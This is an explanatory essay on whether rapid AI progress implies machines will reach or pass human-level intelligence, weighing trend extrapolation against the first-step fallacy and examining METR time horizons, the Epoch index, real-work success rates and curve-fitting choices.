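# Does rapid progress in AI imply that machines will reach or pass human-level intelligence?

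## The argument from the trend and the objection to it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved quickly on almost every measure that researchers track, and there is no obvious reason for improvement to stop at human ability. From this trend, many people conclude that machines will match human intelligence and then exceed it. Critics have replied since the 1960s that early success in a line of research is poor evidence of where that research will lead.

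"Human level" means the performance of people on a stated range of tasks, and the phrase is vague until someone specifies which people, which tasks and how reliably. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches people across most cognitive work. Forecasters define it differently. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom requires common sense and an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across a wide range of domains. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best people in nearly all cognitive work.

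Much of the present confidence comes from scaling, the practice of improving AI models by increasing computing power, data and model size. In Fortune (2025), the psychologist Gary Marcus, a critic of that confidence, traces it to OpenAI's 2020 paper *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. The paper reported that performance follows a power law, meaning that each time model size, data or computing power is multiplied by a given factor, performance improves by the same proportion. Some of these trends held while the input grew more than ten-million-fold.

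### The premises, and the one that is missing

People usually give the argument in something like this form:

1. The capabilities of AI systems have risen steadily for years.
2. Nothing singles out human level as a point where the rise should stop.
3. So AI systems will reach human level and pass it.

The conclusion needs a further premise, which premise 2 does not supply, that the rise will continue at least as far as human level. Similarly, a car with only enough fuel for 30 kilometres will not reach a town 40 kilometres away, even if nothing about the town keeps cars out.

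A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period, and its doubling time is the time it takes to double. Other quantities follow a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that grows almost exponentially at first, slows after an inflection point and levels off at a ceiling. Suppose that on an invented measure people score 100 and the best AI system scores 1 today, with its score at first doubling every year. The table compares pure exponential growth with two sigmoids, which follow the formula C / (1 + (C − 1) × 2^−t), where C is the ceiling and t is the number of years.

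| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling at 1,000 | Ceiling at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 21 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 41 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 57 |

At year 3 an observer with slightly noisy data could not tell the three cases apart. By year 7 two of the curves have passed the human score of 100, but the third never will, because its ceiling is 60. The human score has no special role in any of the curves, and the ceiling is below it only by coincidence. Premise 2 is true in all three columns, but the conclusion is false in one.

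Premise 2 still gives the argument some support. If it is true, progress would stop in a narrow band just below human level only by coincidence, and the coincidence would be greater the closer systems already were. Suppose human level is a score of 100, a system scores 90, and its ceiling is equally likely to lie anywhere from 90 to 1,000. The chance that it stops short of 100 is then 10 in 910, or about 1%. For a system that scores 10, the chance is about 9%. But these figures depend heavily on the assumption that every score is equally likely to be the ceiling. If the ceiling is instead equally likely to be at any *multiple* of the present score, up to the same 1,000, the chances become about 4% and 50%. So the lack of a reason to stop at human level is a fairly strong consideration for a system already close to that level, but a weak one for a system far below it.

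### Four conclusions that people run together

The claim that human-level AI is possible hardly depends on a trend in AI progress. Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer who rejects the alarm about superintelligence, set out Bostrom's case for it premise by premise in *Superintelligence*, a talk on his site, Idle Words. The first premise is that thinking minds exist, and if brains can think, then some arrangement of matter can.

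The claim that machines will eventually reach human-level intelligence is stronger than the claim that they could. It requires people to keep working on the problem until they solve it, with no collapse or lasting change of mind along the way. The claim that it will happen soon is stronger still, because it also depends on how fast progress is. Someone can expect it to happen eventually but not soon, as shown by a 2009 conversation that Luke Muehlhauser quotes in a 2013 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher, thought it obvious that self-improving AI would arrive within one to ten decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson agreed that the laws of physics allow machines far smarter than people, but thought a few thousand years was a more reasonable estimate.

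Most of the public argument is about how soon machines will reach or pass human-level intelligence. Marcus, in Fortune, cites Elon Musk's projection of an AI smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. Bergstrom and West, in *The First-Step Fallacy*, quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who expected systems broadly better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Neither forecast follows from the possibility of such machines, and people can take that possibility seriously without accepting these dates. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* makes this point about MIRI's own research, which it argues is worth starting early whatever the timeline.

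The fourth conclusion is that systems will surpass human level as well as reach it. The best-known statements in this debate are about surpassing it, and they assume that machines will reach it. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1951) asked his audience to assume for the sake of argument that thinking machines are a genuine possibility. He then said that, once the method had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". He was far more cautious about when such machines would arrive. *Mocking AI Panic* (2015) quotes him as calling the prospect "remote" but "not astronomically remote", and as expecting the machines, if they came at all, almost certainly within the next millennium.

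Bostrom compares AI progress to a train journey. However many stops lie between the present and human-level machines, he writes, the next one after that is only a short distance farther on: "The train might not pause or even decelerate at Humanville Station." The comparison is about what happens once machines reach human level, not whether they will. In his preface, Bostrom calls it somewhat likely that the breakthrough will come this century and adds that nobody knows for sure.

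The step from reaching human-level intelligence to passing it has decent support. AI Impacts (2022), a research group, knows of no reason to think that human brains are near the limits of possible intelligence. Some tasks leave little room for improvement. People already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and a machine choosing lunch from a menu might be faster or cheaper but could not get much more value from the choice. Go and many other tasks leave more room. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, on the website Intelligence Explosion, calls human ability an accidental marker that evolution set through constraints such as the slow firing of neurons and the size of skull that fits through a birth canal. Bostrom also cites the statistician I. J. Good's idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines, and the philosopher David Chalmers argues that a method good enough to reach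 human level could probably be extended. These arguments concern what happens after machines reach human level and don't show that present methods will get them there.

### The first-step fallacy

Hubert Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, attacked the missing premise. Dreyfus, a philosopher writing for the RAND Corporation, reviewed the young field and repeatedly found dramatic early success on easy tasks followed by diminishing returns. His model case was machine translation. Programmers soon had a mechanical dictionary that translated word by word, and five government agencies spent about $16 million on the research over roughly ten years. Dreyfus quotes the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who said that researchers had solved many problems quickly and so felt that a working system was close, but they had solved the simplest problems, and the "few" that remained were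 the very hard ones.

Feigenbaum and Feldman, two leading researchers, had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, the first person to climb a tree had made "tangible progress" toward the moon. Mitchell (2021) reports in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* that Dreyfus later called this idea of progress the "first-step fallacy", a name he took from Bar-Hillel, and that he credited his brother Stuart, an engineer, with a version in which a monkey climbs the tree.

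This is a better objection than the familiar remark that trends do not last forever. The climber's progress is real and measurable, and every metre brings him nearer the moon. But he has no reason to think that climbing can get him there, and no amount of data about his rate of ascent will give him one. Calling something a "first step" already assumes that the later steps exist. Dreyfus distinguished two kinds of difficulty a field can face. One is a continuum, like velocity, on which each gain is harder as the speed of light comes closer. The other is a discontinuity, like the one facing the man in the tree. A sigmoid describes the first kind, but the second may not show up on the curve until the climber reaches the top of the tree.

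Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, updated the objection in 2021. The first of four fallacies she identifies is the assumption that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. Admirers called the chess computer Deep Blue the first step of an AI revolution, IBM called its question-answering system Watson a first step into cognitive systems, and others called OpenAI's language model GPT-3 a step toward general intelligence. In each case people saw a machine do something amazing in one area and assumed that the whole field had advanced as much. Mitchell agrees with Dreyfus that the obstacle they overlooked is common sense. Early predictions that proved wrong also support her. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, declared in 1960 that machines would do any work a man can do within twenty years, and Marvin Minsky, another founder,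 expected the problem of creating AI to be substantially solved "within a generation".

Failed forecasts of this kind are much stronger evidence against machines reaching human-level intelligence soon than against their ever reaching it. As Bostrom says, this record shows that the difficulties were greater than the pioneers foresaw, but not how great they are.

Bergstrom and West see the fallacy in claims about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They object to the inference that surprising recent progress makes greater progress inevitable, and they expect the models to keep failing in rare situations that their training data do not cover. Their example, from the writer Ted Chiang, is a self-driving car that has trained on millions of miles of road but still crashes into an overturned truck.

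In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a paper still under review when it appeared, El Louadi (2025) more bluntly calls the case for catastrophic superintelligence a "speculative hypothesis" without empirical warrant. El Louadi's main evidence is that no system has shown sustained self-improvement in the sixty years since Good wrote, and that progress up to 2025 followed smooth scaling laws with no sudden upward bend. This is evidence against an intelligence explosion but not against the argument from the trend, since a system could pass human level by continuing along the same smooth curve. Claims that something has not yet been observed also need rechecking every year, especially in this field.

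### When early progress is evidence

The objection cannot hold in every case, since some first steps do lead to the goal. Muehlhauser says in the MIRI essay that an extrapolation is useful only if progress on the measure is regular enough to project forward and a given level on the measure reliably implies that the goal has been reached.

Chess met both, if the goal is only to beat the world champion. In 1989 David Levy asked participants in the World Computer Chess Championship when a program would do it. Of the 43 whose answers Muehlhauser reports, one named the right year, 1997. Thirteen guessed too early, 28 guessed too late, 11 of them by thirteen years or more, and one said never. People who simply extended the trend, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 1990, were almost exactly right. Their method worked because programs had gained playing strength at a regular pace for two decades,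 and the champion's strength was further along the same scale.

Both Simon and Dreyfus were partly wrong about chess. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. In 1965 Dreyfus pointed out that no program could play even amateur chess, and he argued that good players rely on a global awareness of the board that step-by-step search does not have. Deep Blue reached the champion's level thirty years after Simon's deadline, but it did so by search, the method Dreyfus had doubted, on a scale that nobody had in 1965.

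Translation went differently. The mechanical dictionary met neither condition, and Bar-Hillel was right that it gave no grounds for expecting high-quality translation. Machines achieved it anyway, using a quite different technique. In 2021 Mitchell listed translation between hundreds of languages among the tasks that had proved relatively easy for machines, and she credited deep neural networks. The charge of first-step fallacy is therefore strongest against the claim that a *particular method* will reach the goal, and much weaker against the claim that the field will reach it by some method. People who extend a trend often don't say which claim they mean.

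A more general test is to ask how surprising the early success would be if the goal were out of reach. People can climb trees whether or not the moon is reachable that way, so a successful climb is no evidence either way. For example, someone might start with a 50% probability that current methods lead to human-level intelligence. If success on an easy task has a 90% chance whether or not they do, seeing it leaves the probability at 50%. If success on a harder task has a 60% chance if the methods lead there and a 10% chance if they do not, seeing it raises the probability to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%. These figures are invented, but they show that success is strong evidence only if a dead-end method would probably have failed the task.

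By this test, recent progress is better evidence than the successes of the 1950s were. Bergstrom and West describe the commercial language models as general-purpose tools, which makes Mitchell's contrast between narrow and general harder to apply to them than to Deep Blue. In a lesson whose examples date from January 2025, they also mocked the promise that models which "can't do math yet" would only get better. That July, AI systems earned a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, according to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Well-calibrated people should revise their views when something they thought so unlikely happens.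 It is much less clear how far they should revise their views about AI's common sense, or its ability to deal with overturned trucks, because a mathematics competition tests neither.

### Expecting superhuman AI without the graph

Belief in superhuman AI need not depend on extrapolating trends. Yudkowsky and Soares expect superhuman AI and consider it lethally dangerous, but they decline to predict when it will arrive by extending lines on graphs. In *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, they grant that a line which has been straight for many years will often stay straight for another year or two. Their objection is that we don't know which abilities correspond to a given point on the line. One can plot perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts text, and project it forward. But nobody knows which perplexity corresponds to a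 given strength at chess, let alone to the ability to do something dangerous, until they run the system.

This is Muehlhauser's second condition again, and it is very close to Mitchell's complaint. Sceptics and alarmed believers therefore agree that nobody has a reliable way to convert the measured quantity into general intelligence, but they disagree about how to respond to that ignorance. Yudkowsky and Soares compare their position with that of the physicist Leo Szilard, who in 1939 could warn the United States about nuclear weapons but could not have said that the first bomb would be ready in six years. They say it is easy to predict that the technology will arrive but hard to predict when, and they insist that not knowing when something will come is different from knowing that it is far off.

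MIRI's reply to Cegłowski supports the conclusion with reasons that do not depend on the shape of the progress curve. Engineers can redesign software far more easily than brains, run it on more hardware, and pass whatever one copy learns to all the others. Bostrom also says that his case "need not rely on curve-fitting exercises". Critics can dispute these reasons, but flattening benchmark scores would not refute them.

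Reasons that don't depend on the trend support the claims that superhuman AI is possible and that machines would not stop at human level. They don't establish when this will happen, and Aaronson could accept all of them and still expect to wait a few thousand years. Anyone who claims it will happen soon needs evidence about the rate of progress, which the trend provides. The complaint about perplexity is also weaker than it seems, because perplexity is unusually hard to interpret. When people and machines take the same test, as in chess, the height of the trend line can be compared with human performance.

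### Questions for a judge of the argument

Whoever has to accept or reject the inference in a particular case needs answers to these questions, roughly in this order:

1. Which measure shows the rise, and where on it do people stand?
2. Which curve fits the past data, and how many other curves fit about as well?
3. How much longer should one expect the trend to last, given how long it has lasted already?
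4. Can the computing power, data and money behind it keep growing?
5. Will AI systems speed up AI research enough to change the rate?
6. Does anything hold systems at or just below human level in particular?
7. What probability, by what date, do the answers add up to?
8. Which of the four conclusions does that probability support: possible, eventual, soon, or beyond human level?

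## Choosing a measure and finding human level on it

A rising line on a graph supports a conclusion about human level only if we can mark human level on the vertical axis, as we can for chess ratings but not for perplexity. The measures people cite most often for AI progress fall between these two cases, and they have different flaws.

### Test scores and the Epoch index

The simplest measure is the percentage of questions that a system answers correctly on a fixed test, or benchmark. Finding human level on it is easy, since people can take the same test. But no score can exceed 100%, so scores have to level off near the top even if the systems keep improving. Suppose a system gets 40% of the questions wrong and halves its errors every year. Its scores will be 60%, 80%, 90%, 95% and 97.5%. Someone who looked only at the yearly gains of 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 points would think progress was slowing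 to a stop. And if people score 95% on the test, a machine can beat them by at most five points.

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, extends this complaint to every measure of AI ability. He argues that saying AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" requires a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius means the same amount of extra heat. He thinks no such scale exists for AI. A higher score usually identifies the better system, but it doesn't show how much better that system is. The order of the scores is enough to tell whether a system has already passed people on a test, though predicting when it will pass them also requires a scale with regular steps.

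The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI computes, avoids the ceiling by combining results from many benchmarks into one score per model. It uses item-response theory, a family of statistical techniques that exam designers also use, to estimate every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together from the models' scores. For example, if model A scores 90% on an easy benchmark and 20% on a hard one, and model B scores 50% on the hard one, then B is probably more capable even if it was never tested on the easy one. When the best models have nearly perfect scores on the easy benchmark, the hard one still separates them, and researchers can add harder ones later, so the index has no upper limit.

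The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no score that marks human level. The statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe this as a trade-off. Because Epoch AI doesn't tie the index to anything outside the benchmarks, it can combine many of them, but the resulting number is harder to interpret. The zero point and the size of a unit are conventions, so a model that scores 160 isn't twice as capable as one that scores 80. People could in principle take all the same benchmarks and get a score, but people and models find different things hard, so the human score would depend on which benchmarks were chosen. A steady rise in the ECI is good evidence that models are improving across many tests, but by itself it can't show how far they are from human level.

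### How METR builds a time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, uses human working time as its unit. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a system's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that the system completes half the time. The later version of the measure, which Nguyen and Fithian describe in detail, works as follows:

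1. METR writes the tasks. There are 228 of them, nearly all about software, ranging from looking up a fact to training a classifier. Each comes with instructions and a program that scores the result.
2. Software engineers attempt the tasks against the clock, with about four attempts at a typical task. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks it has no valid measurement and uses an expert's value instead.
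3. The AI system attempts each task several times without help, and METR records each run as a success or a failure. How long the system takes does not count.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the human time for the task.
5. The horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter version.

The curve in step 4 is a logistic curve, with the formula

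log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success and t is the human time in minutes. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable system has a higher α, and β is the amount by which the log odds fall each time the task length doubles. At 50% the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. The release date of the system appears nowhere in the formula. When METR plots horizons against release dates and finds exponential growth, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, the growth comes from the data and not from the way METR fitted each curve.

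Two readings are enough to reconstruct a whole curve. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's first results for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. Going from the longer time to the shorter takes 3.42 halvings, and going from 50% to 80% raises the log odds by 1.39. So β is 1.39 / 3.42, or 0.41, and α comes to 3.31. The formula then gives the chance of success at any other length:

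| Time the task takes a person | Chance that Opus 4.5 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

The system has a horizon of nearly five hours, and the table shows that it fails more than a quarter of the tasks that take a person one hour but completes a third of those that take two working days. People often misread the horizon as meaning that the system can work for five hours, or can do whatever a person can do in that time.

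In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus calls the 50% threshold a low bar and says that the central problem with these systems is reliability, which a graph of 50% success does not address. The curve for Opus 4.5 gives him some support, because at 99% reliability its horizon would be about seven seconds. But that figure deserves little trust, because it is extrapolated into a region with few tasks, where a single badly written scoring program could account for most of the failures. METR has a good statistical reason to prefer 50%, which is that it can locate the point where successes and failures balance more precisely than a point where failures are rare. An employer may still need 99% reliability, however.

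A system with a 50% success rate can also succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if all the runs were independent and the standard fit were right, a system's repeated runs on a task would all have the same result about 60% of the time. In the data, they did so 83% of the time. Much of the uncertainty is therefore about which tasks a system can do, and less is about whether it will repeat a success. This consistency helps users who can learn which tasks to hand over.

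No single point on this scale marks human level, because the scale measures tasks by how long people take to finish them. An engineer who finishes a four-hour task has by definition met the standard for that length, and the same is true of a four-month task. Anyone who wants to mark human level has to choose a length, such as the month of work to which Kwa and colleagues projected their trend, and argue that a system that handles tasks of that length can do the job. The argument is easier for work that divides into short, separate tasks, but Marcus notes that a software engineer may oversee projects lasting months or years.

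### Equal multiples are not equal steps

On METR's chart, 3 minutes is as far from 30 minutes as 30 minutes is from 5 hours, because both steps are a factor of ten. The two steps represent equal gains only if each doubling of human time makes tasks harder for AI systems by the same amount, as METR's formula assumes.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption on METR's public results for all 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated how hard each task was for AI from the record of which systems solved it, and did not require the relation between difficulty and human time to be a straight line. The relation was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. On average, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is barely harder for AI than one that takes 3 minutes. A small gain in ability can therefore raise a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while the next tenfold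 increase requires a much larger gain. The revised models predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's approach did on all twelve scores compared, although the difference for most individual systems was too small to separate from noise.

Most of the trend survives the corrections. They matter mainly for systems of the GPT-4 generation, whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves nearly match. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted their estimates of ability without converting them to minutes, and rescaled them to fit METR's chart, they got almost exactly METR's points. They suggest that METR's method may have been tracking ability all along, and doing so better than it tracked time.

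Forecasting is harder because the relation between human time and difficulty for AI may not stay straight for tasks longer than those now in the suite. If week-long tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than day-long ones, horizons will rise sharply with little change in ability, whereas if they are far more difficult, horizons will level off even as ability keeps rising. Human time may also be a poor guide outside software. METR found that it predicted AI success badly on video-understanding tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian cite a similar result by Mertens and colleagues for a broad range of work in the economy.

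### Where the tasks run out

To place a system on the curve, METR needs both tasks that the system solves and tasks that it fails, and the best systems now fail too few. Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The estimate was twice that of the previous leader, released two months before, and it added to the impression that progress was accelerating. Lee says nobody can tell whether the acceleration was real with an interval that wide. David Rein of METR also calls the measurement "extremely noisy."

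METR's (2026) account of the revised suite lists only 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for 5 of them, and the other 26 times are estimates. With so few long tasks, solving one more can greatly change a system's estimated horizon. Suppose the horizon depended on five tasks of equal length, and the system solved four of them instead of three. Its success rate at that length would be 80% instead of 60%, and on a curve as steep as the one for Opus 4.5, this would multiply the horizon by more than five. METR fits its curve to the whole suite, which makes the estimate somewhat more stable, but the short tasks provide little information about a system that solves nearly all of them.

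By early 2026 METR was calling even the expanded suite "nearly saturated", and its chart in that form ended in May with Claude Mythos Preview, at about 16 hours. Marcus disputes that Mythos "broke" the graph, arguing that the same tasks can still measure longer horizons at a stricter threshold. He is right about the stricter threshold, since the model's horizon at 80% success was only about four hours, well within the suite's range. Switching to 80% would let METR keep using the suite for a while, but not for very long if horizons keep growing at anything like the past rate.

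Researchers can also infer horizons beyond the suite's range from a different measure. The technology writer Ramez Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the 80% horizon of models in METR's sample doubled with about every five points on the ECI. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, made a similar conversion from Anthropic's internal index and put the strongest available models at 30 to 40 hours. The longest tasks in METR's suite took about 30 hours, so an estimate like Todd's assumes that the link between the two measures holds in a range where nobody has checked it.

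### Benchmark tasks and real work

The larger doubt is whether horizons on METR's tasks reflect what systems can do at work. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that they are almost no evidence of this. He objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people, and he lists differences between the tasks and real work that METR concedes. A program scores every task, which rules out most questions of judgement. No task involves dealing with other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource or penalise mistakes. Lee adds that in real workplaces it is often unclear what needs doing, goals change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether someone did the job well.

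METR anticipated part of this criticism. In the original study, Kwa and colleagues rated tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as irreversible mistakes and unclear feedback. AI systems did worse on the messier tasks, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. If that pattern holds for real work, the benchmark overstates how capable the systems are but gets their rate of improvement roughly right. However, even the messiest tasks in the study could be scored by a program.

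OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often coding agents finish tasks from the company's actual research work without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists rates for broader categories from August to October, including 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

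These rates allow a rough estimate like the one for Opus 4.5. If we treat the two bands as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their geometric midpoints, a logistic curve through the two October rates crosses 50% at about 2 hours 13 minutes and 80% at about 16 minutes. The same calculation for March gives 51 minutes and 13 minutes. So the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, while the 80% horizon grew by less than a third. The 80% figures are sensitive to small changes in the rates because they lie far below the task lengths in the data. If the October rate on the longer tasks had been 33%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, and if it had been 37%, the horizon would be under 10 minutes.

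Naam argues that the famous charts are "badly misleading", citing figures from OpenAI and similar ones from Google. He estimates that AI systems reach 80% success on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. Horizons inferred from ECI scores are roughly six hours for Google, or 41 times his estimate, and nine hours for OpenAI, or 33 times. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projected one.

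A large gap remains without the conversion from the ECI. In METR's own runs on tasks, Mythos had an 80% horizon of four hours, which is 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI (16 minutes) and 27 times his figure for Google (nine minutes), though the models differ. The claim about growth is weaker because it concerns the 80% threshold, where small errors in the success rates move the horizon a long way, and the rough calculation above shows much faster growth at 50%. Naam's figures also fall in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found human time to be nearly unrelated to difficulty. If real tasks behave the same way, part of the gap in minutes corresponds to very little difference in ability.

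Much of the remaining gap may come from the two sides timing different people. METR times generally skilled programmers who are new to the task, while someone who already knows the field and the code may be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's and Google's estimates refer to their own experienced staff, a task they call one hour could count as ten on METR's scale. Naam accepts this point but replies that his gaps are far larger than tenfold. Dividing them by ten, however, would reduce them from 33-fold and 41-fold to 3.3 and 4.1, which is about two doublings. Ten is the upper estimate, and dividing by five would still leave gaps of about seven and eight.

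The mix of tasks also affects the OpenAI figures. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports the company's warning that researchers choose what to delegate and may choose differently as the agents improve. Suppose they delegated only two kinds of work, monitoring, with a 79% success rate, and serving code, with a 25% success rate. If monitoring went from a fifth of the tasks to half of them, the overall rate would rise from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the agents. Researchers who trust an agent more may also give it harder problems within the same band of lengths, and the overall rate would then understate the improvement.

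Systems with a low rate of unaided success can still be useful. Infobae reports that in an internal poll at OpenAI, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. This poll also compares a model with a human worker, but the researchers could correct the model's mistakes, which METR's test does not allow.

METR has since brought its evaluations closer to messy work, in a 20 November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and that some abilities continue to improve exponentially. The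 models did worse on work that called for judgement. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 and similar models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

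The evidence from real work therefore lowers the estimate of how long a task systems can complete today, by a factor of between a few and a few dozen, but it does not show that they have stopped improving. A forecaster who extrapolates from a benchmark's current level and trend will probably predict human level too early, and by more for work whose results are hard to check.

### The choices that define human level

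Some of the disagreement between Naam and the forecasters he criticises would remain even with perfect data, because they measure AI against different humans. METR's baseline is a competent professional who is new to the task. A company deciding whether to replace an employee needs to compare the system with someone who knows the job. For a claim about superintelligence, the comparison is with the best people in the world. Forecasters have to specify which comparison they mean, since a professional new to the task may take ten times as long as someone who knows the job.

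A definition of human-level intelligence also has to say which tasks count. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes the abilities of current models as "jagged", meaning that a model may match experts on demanding tasks and fail at others that most people find simple. A definition that requires human performance on *most* tasks may therefore be met years before one that requires it on *all* of them, which depends on the tasks the systems do worst. The choice of tasks also affects the measured rate of progress. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration on its measures was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can train models more easily because a computer can check the answers. A definition based on those subjects would give an early date for human-level intelligence.

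A measure should also include reliability, and specify whether success means passing once or every time. ShellBench, a benchmark of everyday chores such as handling email, calendars and bills, tests each system three times under identical conditions. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score but succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. If runs were independent, a system would need a 79% chance of passing each one to have a 50% chance of passing all three. People also fail some tasks, but METR leaves failed human attempts out of its task times. Its horizons therefore relate an AI system's success rate to how long successful people took, not to how often people succeed.

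A system that can do a task only at ten times the cost of a person has reached human level in one sense, but it won't replace people. METR has proposed measuring an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and a human worker achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value than the person only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people spent about $2,500 worth of work on each 1% gain in speed, though this figure is very uncertain. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend, had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300, so even the best was better value than a person only for small jobs. OpenAI's median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October, which would pay for 16 hours of human work at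 the $150 hourly rate METR assumed.

A usable definition specifies all of these terms. For example, one might say that AI has reached human level in software when a system completes, without help, 80% of the tasks that take an experienced engineer on the project one working week, and costs no more than the engineer. Changing only the success rate and the comparison worker can greatly change the answer. Measured against METR's baseline workers, Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of almost five hours at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. If an engineer who knows the project works ten times faster than METR's baseline, those 27 minutes become less than three. The first figure is about 100 times the last, a difference of nearly seven doublings, although both come from the same runs of the same system. Forecasting panels also choose different terms, so their dates for human-level AI can't be compared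 without checking what each panel meant.

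## Fitting a curve to past progress

After choosing a measure and a threshold, forecasters fit a curve to the scores of past systems and extend it until it crosses the threshold. For time horizons, they usually fit an exponential. METR's chart is the best-known example, and the dates people take from it depend heavily on how they fit the curve.

### A straight line on a logarithmic scale

METR takes the models that set a record when they came out and plots the logarithm of each one's horizon against its release date. Exponential growth is a straight line on that scale, with the formula

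log₂ h = a + b × d

where h is the horizon and d is the release date in days. The method of least squares picks the a and b that make the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line as small as possible. Each unit of log₂ h is one doubling, so b is the number of doublings per day and 1/b is the doubling time.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives GPT-4, from March 2023, a time horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, one of 320 minutes. That is 6.5 doublings in 986 days, or one every 151 days. METR's line through all the record-setting models since 2023 is steeper, with a doubling time of 131 days. Horizons barely grew at first, and a second version of GPT-4 from November 2023 reached only 3.6 minutes, so the early points lie below a line drawn from the first model to the last. A least-squares fit passes closer to those points, which makes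 it steeper.

Changing the first year of the data changes the slope even more. The last column below shows how many months or years it would take for horizons to grow from 12 hours, the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, to 167 hours, a working month. That is a 13.9-fold increase, or 3.8 doublings.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year | From 12 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 25 months |
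| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 16 months |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 11 months |

If the count starts in February 2026, when METR published its first result for Opus 4.6, AI systems would reach month-long tasks in early 2028, mid-2027 or January 2027, depending on the doubling time. All three doubling times come from the same table, and a forecaster could reach any of these dates without making a mistake.

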